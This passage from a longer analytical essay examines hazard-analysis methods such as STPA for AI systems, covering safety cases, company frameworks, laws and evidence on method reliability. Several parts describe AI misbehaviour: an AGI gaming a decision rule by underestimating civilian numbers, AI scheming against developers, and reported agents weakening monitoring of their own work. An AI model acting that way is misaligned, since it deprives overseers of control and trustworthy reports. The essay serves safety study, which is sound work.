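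The feedback has to come from equipment other than MILTON and should also show whether the constraint achieves its purpose. Staff might release every plan after two seconds, and the logs would still show that ten minutes had passed. The authority could occasionally insert a plan with a known fault to see whether staff reject it.

A test also needs a pass mark, and a small number of trials gives only weak evidence. If a safeguard works in all of n independent trials, the authority can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 14 per cent for 20 trials, and it takes about 300 trials without a failure to reach 1 per cent. Engineers could send 300 unauthorised requests to the sign computer in an afternoon, but planting 300 faulty plans among the real ones would take months and annoy the staff. This difference in testing time is a good reason to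 let equipment enforce a constraint where it can.

### Safeguards on developers, inside the AGI and around it

For The Executor, Salmon and colleagues proposed three groups of safeguards, which apply to the developers of an AGI, the AGI itself and the wider system around it. The grouping did not come from the risk assessment, as Salmon, Hancock and Carden had already used it in a 2019 article in The Conversation, five years before the study appeared. The University of the Sunshine Coast's project page repeats the grouping and describes a three-year plan to design and test safeguards in each group.

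| Group | What the researchers include | A possible version for The Executor (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| On developers | Measures to ensure that designers and developers create safe systems | A purchase contract that requires a hazard analysis before the first flight |
| Within the AGI | "Common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules | A rule against firing if the aircraft estimates that too many civilians are nearby |
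| In the wider system | Regulation, codes of practice, operating procedures, monitoring and infrastructure | A weapons lock that opens only with a code from a human commander |

The 2019 article explains that measures designed for people will not be enough because many of them work through consciousness, emotions or moral values, and an AGI could do harm without any of these. The threat of a court martial may restrain a pilot but would probably not restrain The Executor. It could still restrain the officer who approves the aircraft for service, and a fine could still change what the manufacturer builds.

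Engineers cannot yet install "common sense" or "morals" and test them against a pass mark, so these are research problems rather than safeguards. A decision rule is easier to specify. But the rule in the table depends on the aircraft's own estimate of how many civilians are nearby, and an AGI that sacrificed other values to its mission could satisfy the rule by underestimating that number. The weapons lock may also depend on the AGI, because the commander may use the same estimate to decide whether to send the code. A second source for the estimate, such as a separate surveillance aircraft, would improve the lock more than a stronger code would.

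Responsibility for managing some risks falls almost entirely to one group. If crews lose their skills because the AGI flies every mission, no rule inside the aircraft will restore those skills, so the air force would have to schedule missions without the AGI.

### What human factors specialists want to do

In 2023, ten human factors researchers independently wrote short answers to the same three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which ideas from their field matter most, and how the field can help. Six of them also worked on the Executor study.

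Most of the programme concerns human factors specialists' access to AI development. The researchers want these specialists to work with AI developers from the first design onwards, without waiting to be invited. They also want the specialists to publish in computer science journals and train people who are equally skilled in both fields. Policymakers and developers should help write the recommendations, because they will have to carry them out. One contributor borrows a routine from industrial change management, which is to prepare contingency plans, monitor each change after it takes effect and keep the ability to reverse it.

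The ten disagree about much else. One thinks that AGI is impossible and that effort should go into narrow systems for dull, dirty or dangerous work. Another expects the whole profession to have little influence, because companies adopt human-centred design only when it pays and AI develops faster than professional standards. A third criticises the methods and says that most produce a static picture, take a long time to apply and may need computer simulation to keep up with an AGI that improves itself. This researcher also suspects that hierarchical methods such as STAMP will not suit future systems that behave more like networks.

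They also disagree about safeguards within the AGI. One suggests giving each goal of a road-managing AGI a minimum and a maximum priority, so that it could not abandon safety for speed. Another objects that such schemes assume human values are consistent enough to express as quantities, and expects every new formula to start an arms race with the AGI. In MILTON's case, the objection seems weaker for crashes, which an authority can count, than for fairness or privacy. But even with a minimum priority for safety, somebody would have to decide how many extra injuries, if any, a faster ambulance service would justify.

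These are opinions, and the contributors all came from human factors, so it is unsurprising that they agree the field has a critical role. No AI developer took part. The programme also leaves out the practical first step of deciding which team inside a company would do what, and what it would hand over.

### Building a safety case from the losses down

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, offers a more definite product. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several researchers had already proposed that AI companies write them. Mylius suggests building the argument from the results of an STPA, so that each claim rests on a more specific one. Applied to the motorway example, the chain would run as follows:

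1. MILTON is safe enough to manage this state's motorways.
2. That is true if the road authority prevents every unacceptable loss, including deaths.
3. It can prevent deaths if it prevents the hazards that lead to them, such as vehicles that are too close to avoid a collision.
4. Particular commands prevent that hazard, including the staff's power to suspend MILTON's authority.
5. Each command could be unsafe in certain ways. Staff might suspend MILTON's authority before the convoys have spread out.
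6. Each unsafe command has loss scenarios, such as a vehicle update that the control room never heard about.
7. For each scenario there is evidence that a safeguard works, for example trial records of vehicles that keep a safe gap without MILTON.

If a manufacturer adopts a new way of keeping vehicles apart, for example, the links show which claims the change affects, as the codes do in an STPA. A reviewer can also dispute one link without rejecting the whole case.

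Mylius argues that a company needs a systematic method to reach high assurance, because without one it cannot show that it has missed nothing important. That is fair, but a systematic method does not prove this either. Each step of the analysis adds an unstated claim that there are no other losses, hazards or scenarios. STPA supports this claim much better for the types of unsafe command than for the scenarios. A good safety case would state these claims explicitly and record who has tried to refute them.

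Large numbers of scenarios also make a safety case harder to support, so broad safeguards are worth more to it than a separate fix for each scenario. Suppose that a case rests on 250 scenarios, about as many as in the coding agent study, each with its own safeguard, and that reviewers are 99 per cent sure each safeguard works. If their doubts are independent, the chance that all 250 work is 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent. Some failures would do no harm, so the chance that the system is safe may be higher. If ten broad safeguards covered all the scenarios, the same confidence in each would give 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

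Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Mylius, thinks AI companies are unlikely to write high-assurance safety cases because they would struggle to achieve good enough security and to deal with the risk of AI that schemes against its developers. Mylius replies that the loss scenarios would still improve a company's deployment decision without such a case. In a demonstration on the oversight of an AI agent inside a company, Mylius found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that an earlier sketch of a safety case had not made explicit.

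A company can also use the scenarios to decide which tests of its models matter. For example, if a safeguard relies on the AI being unable to persuade its human reviewers, the company needs to test how persuasive the model is and decide in advance what score would make the safeguard unreliable. It needs monitoring where the analysis finds missing feedback, and an emergency procedure where a late command would be dangerous. Mylius suggests sharing loss scenarios with governments too, so that they could rehearse their response to a serious incident.

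### What the companies' frameworks leave open

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will judge and limit the dangers of their most capable models. Mylius examined those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

This still seems to be true of Anthropic. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic's own specialists carry out the assessment, and colleagues then look for gaps and weaknesses in the method. The process is demanding, but it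 prescribes no procedure for finding hazards that nobody has thought of. In its first Risk Report under the current generation of the policy, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a small number of "particularly salient" catastrophic risks.

The policy comes close to the idea of a safety case. Until February 2026, Anthropic required itself to write an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned goals once its models passed a certain capability threshold in AI research. The current policy recommends that all leading developers make "a strong argument" for safety, for example that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. It also admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, a disagreement that a common method could narrow.

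Mylius's claim is less reliable for the other two leading companies, because both have replaced the documents it was based on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies, lists a second version of OpenAI's framework and a third of Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI added a governance framework in May 2026. A company may also use a method it does not publish. Mylius's first recommendation is that each developer should name its hazard analysis method in its framework, which would easily settle the matter.

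### What laws and standards ask for

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first law in the United States to make large AI developers publish details of how they prevent risks to public safety. According to Anthropic, a key requirement is that developers publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's endorsement of the bill also lists duties to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, and protect whistleblowers. Developers that break the commitments in their frameworks face financial penalties.

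On this account, the law makes a developer disclose how it assesses risk and then do what it disclosed, but does not tell it how to search for hazards. A company that relied on an annual workshop could comply by disclosing that. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* offers a likely reason, which is that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. An omission from the frameworks could therefore easily pass into the laws. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

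Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on the standard the auditor checks the company against. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own main procedures, but the review will not cover whether the results were good. An auditor with that remit could confirm that a company had assessed every risk on its list without checking whether the list was complete.

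The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act, seems to come closer to calling for a method. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, with separate steps for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. An STPA would fit the first two steps, although a company could also start from a list of familiar dangers. A separate identification step at least lets a regulator ask, for example, who searched for risks and when they stopped.

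Regulators who wanted to ask for more could now point to a published standard. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, defines the terms and steps of an STPA and the documents it should produce. MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) explains that a companion document, J3187, gives advice on how to do the work. The standard covers pure data products as well as physical machines, so software developers can use it. Its listed uses include defence contracts that make STPA compulsory. A government buying something like The Executor could therefore require the manufacturer to use STPA without waiting for an AI law.

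The standard would give an auditor a definite set of documents to request, but even a complete set would not show that the people who filled it in understood the system.

### Starting with the worst losses

AI companies have reason to resist this work, because a full analysis of a large system takes time, and the company may have changed the model, the tools and the staff before it is finished. Engineers who spend months on minor hazards may also have less attention for the serious ones.

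Mylius replies that analysts can begin with the losses that matter most. They still have to draw the control structure and check every command, but they need to write scenarios only for the unsafe commands that could lead to those losses. Suppose a system has 25 commands. Checking each one against the four types of unsafe control action gives 100 combinations, of which 60 turn out to be dangerous. If each dangerous combination has four scenarios and only 12 combinations could cause deaths, analysts who focus on deaths write 48 scenarios instead of 240.

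Companies can also reuse much of the work. The people who approve code or shut down an agent probably change less often than the model does, so one diagram, with corrections, might serve for several releases. Mylius adds that language models could take on some of the clearly defined tasks, and that a small trial at Google produced useful results with little staff time. Mylius also concludes from the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, that analysts should keep their work focused on action so that it does not become paperwork for its own sake.

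Starting with the worst losses convincingly answers the complaint about speed, but it gives up part of the reason for using a systematic method. Analysts will search thoroughly for how the outcomes the company already fears could happen, and they will not notice a loss that nobody listed. The insulin study had a similar limitation. A company could reduce this problem by asking outsiders, including some who bear the risks, to propose losses before the analysts choose among them. That would add days to the work rather than months.

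Mylius proposes a pilot to find out what the method costs and what it adds:

1. Choose one threat and assign one or two people to it.
2. Train them, which should take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety.
3. Have them interview the people who know the system and draw its control structure.
4. List the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
5. Compare these with the risks that the company has already identified.
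6. Develop safeguards against any new risks and repeat the analysis to see if they work.
7. Record the hours spent and judge whether the new findings were worth them.

A pilot inside a company would have the information about staffing and authority that Carlucci and colleagues could not get from public documents. The comparison in the fifth step needs more care, because two people who spend several months looking for risks will probably find some new ones whatever method they use. The company could give a second pair the same hours and interviews but let them work in their usual way. Someone who did not know which pair had produced each finding could then judge how serious it was.

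## How reliable the methods are

A company that ran the pilot Mylius proposes would learn how well STPA worked for two people on one system. Before relying on any of these methods, it would also want to know whether different analysts find the same risks, whether the risks are real, and whether finding them is worth the effort. Researchers have measured agreement between analysts fairly directly. They have weaker evidence that the risks are real, and most of the evidence on the effort required comes from people who promote the methods.

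### Whether analysts agree with each other and with themselves

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured the reliability of three methods, meaning how consistent their results are when one person uses a method twice and when two people use it separately. All three are for explaining past accidents rather than predicting risks, but one of them, CAST, is the companion to STPA. The others are AcciMap, which Rasmussen devised to show the causes of an accident at each level from government down to equipment, and AcciNet, a newer method based on a network of tasks.

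Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors attended workshops in Queensland. They practised each method for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, then spent an hour working alone on the 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving test car. They repeated both exercises four weeks later. For CAST, the researchers supplied a finished control structure and a list of 17 factors that contributed to the crash. Participants had to attach each factor to a command or feedback channel and then classify what had gone wrong there.

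On average, analysts repeated about 66 per cent of their earlier choices of channel and 43 per cent of their earlier classifications, both below the 80 per cent the researchers had set as acceptable.

A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two analysts also agree about every item that neither of them picks. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of this:

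MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

H is the number of items both analysts pick, C the number neither picks, F the number only the first picks, and M the number only the second picks. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship between their answers.

Suppose two analysts consider the same 100 possible risks from MILTON and each list 20, with 12 on both lists. Then H is 12, F and M are each 8, and C is 72, so the MCC is (864 − 64)/1,600, or 0.5. Each analyst has missed eight of the other's 20 risks, even though they agree about 84 of the 100.

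| Method | MCC, same analyst four weeks apart (mean) | MCC, different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

CAST had the highest agreement between analysts, with a score close to that of the invented example. The figures for agreement between analysts come from ten of the more experienced participants, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, people using CAST agreed with their own earlier work no better than they agreed with each other. An analyst's expertise changes little in four weeks, so differences in expertise cannot explain all the disagreement.

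The workshop was easier than real work in some ways and harder in others. Analysts normally have to draw the control structure and find the causes themselves, which gives them many more opportunities to differ. But they normally also work in teams and have more than an hour. Only two of the 30 participants had rated their CAST expertise as medium or high beforehand.

The choice of method may matter more than the choice of analyst. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an earlier comparison by Goncalves Filho and colleagues, who used four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. When different analysts used the same method, the causes they identified overlapped by 65 per cent with CAST and 38 per cent with AcciMap. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8 per cent.

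In a similar test by human factors researchers, participants predicted risks using STPA, EAST broken links and Net-HARMS on two occasions. The researchers measured consistency by comparing each participant's results across the two occasions, and accuracy by comparing the results with an expert standard. Participants identified the most risks with STPA. But all three methods had only weak to moderate scores on both measures, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The test therefore gives companies no reason to expect more consistent results from STPA than from broken links.

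### Comparing analysts with an expert's list

Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) has had more of this testing than most methods. Its developers designed it for organisations that run outdoor activities, and first applied it to a five-day camping and rafting programme. An analyst maps the tasks involved, considers how each could go wrong, and then identifies what the developers call "emergent risks", the new risks that arise when a problem in one task affects another. On the rafting programme, for example, a late booking might be harmless in itself but leave the guide without time to check the river level.

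In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) trained 67 healthcare practitioners in Queensland to use Net-HARMS and asked them to identify the risks of giving patients medicines. The researchers compared the answers with an expert analysis that they treated as the "gold standard". The practitioners performed poorly on both ordinary and emergent risks, although they knew the work well.

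Results improve when several people's lists of risks are combined. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) found that individuals in both groups did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but each group's combined list did much better. *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (Dallat, 2018) also concluded that finding the largest number of credible risks requires several analysts.

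Combining the lists of several analysts can find more risks than relying on one. If each analyst has a 40 per cent chance of finding a given risk, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of five analysts finds it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 per cent. But combining lists also combines mistakes. If each analyst adds five unfounded risks that nobody else lists, the group has 25 unfounded risks to investigate. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns about this problem in accident analysis. A group will also miss any risk that depends on a fact none of its members knows.

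An AI company should have several people search for risks separately before they meet. If they work together from the start, the first confident suggestion may shape everyone else's list. The company should also be cautious about an audit by a single outside analyst, since another analyst might well have found different problems.

All these accuracy scores depend on the expert's list being right. In the study by Dallat and colleagues, the first two authors, who had helped to develop Net-HARMS, wrote the expert analysis, and specialists reviewed it. The test therefore partly measured how well other people could reproduce the developers' own work. When a specialist looked at the "false alarms", the risks that participants had listed but the experts had not, many seemed potentially credible, so participants may have lost marks for noticing risks the experts had missed.

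The problem is worse for a system that does not exist. An expert on rafting has seen rivers, guides and accidents, but an expert on MILTON could only read the same description as everyone else, and probably the same books about AGI. Scoring against that expert's list would reward people for listing the usual fears and count a new and serious danger as a false alarm. A better test would be to mix the risks from several teams and have traffic staff judge each one without knowing who proposed it. This would show which risks seem plausible to people who know the roads, but it would not show which ones would happen.

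Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing predictions with real accidents. Dallat, Salmon and Goode did this for Net-HARMS in *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems* and found that it could identify almost all the risks involved in a set of accidents from the same field. This is encouraging, but the method's developers did the analysis themselves, and people who work in a field usually know how its accidents happen. The result also doesn't show how many of the other predicted risks were real.

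### Comparisons with failure mode analysis

Known flaws that the analysts haven't been told about are a better standard for judging a method than an expert's opinion. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that evaluated STPA this way. About 20 FAA specialists took part, with others from NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The organisers then told them about problems that had appeared in service.

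The participants found dangerous flaws that the earlier teams had missed. In a survey afterwards, everyone who answered thought STPA gave them a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. Most thought it would catch the faults in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, although some who answered that question had missed part of the discussion of the aircraft.

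The survey shows that experienced regulators found the method convincing, but it did not measure accuracy. Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many participants found each flaw or how many supposed flaws turned out to be harmless. Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. The choice of systems also favoured STPA. If a system was chosen because the standard methods had missed a flaw in it, those methods had already failed on that system. A fairer exercise would include systems whose worst flaws were found by failure mode analysis, to test whether people using STPA would find them too.

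Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. Several of these compare STPA with FMEA, fault trees or functional hazard analysis, a method for identifying how each function of an aircraft could fail.

| Who ran the comparison | System | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang University, 2013 | Aircraft modifications and navigation software | FMEA and fault trees | The older methods did not prevent the unsafe behaviour behind 20 serious events; STPA identified the gaps |
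| Embraer, 2016 | Aircraft smoke control | Standard safety assessment | STPA found more accidents caused by interactions, and hidden assumptions about people |
| MIT and the US Air Force, 2017 | Uncrewed aircraft that avoids other traffic | Functional hazard analysis | The older method missed most of the dangerous failures of coordination |
| MIT, 2020 | Cooling system with automation and human operators | FMEA and fault trees | Only STPA found the flaws that led to catastrophic events |

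Thomas's 2020 comparison has the best design of the four. Separate teams of professionals used each method, and none knew about the incidents that had followed. But it covers only one system, and the summary omits the number of teams and how long each one worked.

The 2017 result includes figures but uses a weaker standard. The researchers divided dangerous coordination failures into nine categories. Functional hazard analysis did not cover five of them, which contained about 45 per cent of the known scenarios, and it missed 55 per cent of the scenarios in the other four. In total, it missed about three-quarters of the known scenarios (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55). But STPA had identified the scenarios used as the standard, so it was almost certain to do better by this measure. The researchers had also extended STPA specifically to deal with coordination.

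Most of the 60 cases come from presentations at workshops on STAMP and STPA, which people who tried the method and gave up had little reason to attend. The cases may also understate what the method finds, since companies seldom want to publish flaws in their own products. The FAA project's participants pointed out that a manufacturer has little incentive to show a regulator new safety concerns raised by a new method.

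Other researchers have reported more mixed results. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several comparisons. Two of them, on autonomous ships, concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. Sun and colleagues applied STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM to automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in each. For mobile robots, Bensaci and colleagues judged STPA better than bowtie analysis, which diagrams the causes and consequences of one unwanted event, but recommended using both. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can lead analysts to different causes and remedies.

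The older methods also have trouble with consistency. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that researchers had found low reliability in some of the methods hospitals use. A company that rejected STPA because analysts disagree would therefore need evidence that they agree more with another method.

For a company with a coding agent, these comparisons support using STPA alongside an ordinary failure analysis. A full disk that silently stops the monitoring logs, for example, is a simple component failure, and an engineer checking a list of components would probably find it faster than someone drawing a control structure.

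### Predictions that later events matched

The best single case for STPA's ability to predict is Rolls-Royce's 2014 analysis of an engine control system that had already passed the standard assessments and two years of flight tests. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysis found a shared cause of failure that could have been catastrophic, as well as 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Rolls-Royce had to make several late design changes.

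Similar systems on other aircraft, developed without STPA, later shut down both engines unexpectedly on two occasions. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the Rolls-Royce analysis had described the same unsafe commands, missing requirements and unexpected pilot actions. The response after the second event included a software change and new procedures that matched the analysis's recommendations.

This is much better evidence than a survey, because the prediction was specific and came years before the events. But Thomas, who promotes STPA, judged how well the prediction matched the events. Nobody has published a similar account of all the other STPA predictions, including those that have not come true, so the case shows that the method can predict an accident but not how often it does.

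Events in 2026 allow a rougher comparison for AI agents. OpenAI published cases of its agents misbehaving, and in October it described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. That month, METR reported coverage gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

The weakened monitoring resembles a hazard from the coding agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, in which an agent influences the tools its company uses to evaluate it. It also resembles the MILTON study's finding that supervisors lose control when they do not learn what the AI is doing. An analyst using STPA would also examine the instruction, because the staff who gave it and the agent understood it differently. METR's finding is relevant to the share of agent activity that monitors cover, one of the figures Carlucci and colleagues wanted companies to report.

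These resemblances are weak evidence for the methods, partly because the predictions are broad. Suppose a study lists eight general hazards, and a reader looking back has a 30 per cent chance of accepting each one as a match for a given incident. If the judgements are independent, the chance that the reader accepts at least one is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94 per cent. The MILTON study lists 363 risks, so a determined reader could match almost any incident to one of them.

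As with The Executor, the analysts may also have known what to expect from other sources. The coding agent study appeared in 2026 and drew on the companies' own descriptions of their monitoring, and people had worried about AI systems evading supervision long before anyone applied STPA to them. Crediting STPA with the prediction would require evidence that people with the same documents and time, but without STPA, had failed to make it.

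A company could set up a stronger test now by having two teams, one using STPA and one not, write down specific predictions of failures over the next year. Each prediction would name the agent, the command, the circumstances and the safeguard that would fail. At the end of the year, a judge who did not know which team had written each prediction would compare the predictions with the incident log. The company would have to allow for predictions that did not come true because it had fixed the problem in the meantime, perhaps by recording each fix and whether engineers found that the danger had been real.

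### What the work costs

Google's pilot of STPA provides the clearest figures on how much work the method takes. In a 2021 account cited by Mylius, Falzone and Thomas report that two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. The engineers found defects that, if caught at the design stage, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents.

If "part-time" meant half of each working week, the analysis took five person-months, or about five weeks of one engineer's time per incident. A major incident at a company of Google's size can easily cost more than that. This comparison leaves out the cost of fixing the defects and of investigating any suspected defects that were harmless. It also depends on a judgement, made after the incidents, about what engineers would have done with an earlier warning. They might have dismissed the finding as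 too unlikely to matter.

The pilot concerned service interruptions, which happen often enough to be counted. An AI company cannot make the same calculation for a catastrophic loss of control, because it has no record of catastrophes with and without the analysis. It could measure smaller results, such as how many duties the analysts found that nobody was responsible for, or how much faster staff could stop an agent afterwards. If the work paid for itself by preventing ordinary failures, the company could start without first putting a value on preventing a catastrophe.

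A company starting out with STPA may also need more than two engineers and five months. Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team should normally include an experienced facilitator, a role that typically requires years of leading large projects. Reading papers and attending workshops is not enough, and people already skilled in another method often find the change of mindset hardest. The FAA did not have enough experienced staff of its own to review an STPA that a manufacturer submitted.

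Some companies have nevertheless found the method quick. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the defence company L3Harris reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques, and Boeing called it "relatively simple and straightforward to use". L3Harris also found it hard to train people without an expert instructor. The two experiences are compatible if the method is fast only for teams that have an expert. Most AI companies would start without one and would have to compete with aircraft and car manufacturers for the few qualified people.

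Difficulty of use is also a problem in the wider family of methods. Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, rated a selection of methods for studying people and technology together. They found gaps in usability and in coverage of influences from outside the system. The ratings were their own, and one of the researchers, Stanton, helped to develop EAST, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults.

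### Language models as analysts

Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the work, which would make these methods more practical if expert time is their main constraint. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* proposed in 2023 that language models could suggest links between the causes of an accident, the part of AcciMap on which analysts were least consistent, but said the idea was still untested.

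Carlucci and colleagues have since checked the loss scenarios that a language model wrote for their coding agent study. Such checks are good at removing invented scenarios, such as one that depends on a command the system does not have. They are much worse at revealing missing ones, because a reviewer sees only the scenarios on the list.

To measure omissions, a tester needs a system with known flaws, as in Thomas's comparison of methods on the cooling system. The flaws must also be missing from the model's training data. For example, a model that had read the investigation into the Uber crash could score well by repeating the findings without analysing anything. An AI company could use unpublished incidents from its own records, giving the model only documents written before each incident. The tester would then count the known flaws the model found, the known flaws it missed, and the scenarios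 it proposed that could not happen in that system.

Running the model several times would probably help less than adding human analysts. Suppose that a model finds 40 per cent of the flaws and that half of the remaining 60 per cent involve something it never considers. Repeated runs can then find at most 70 per cent of the flaws, however many the company does. The five independent analysts in the earlier example would find 92 per cent on average. A different model, or one engineer who knows how the night shift works in practice, might add more than another hundred runs.
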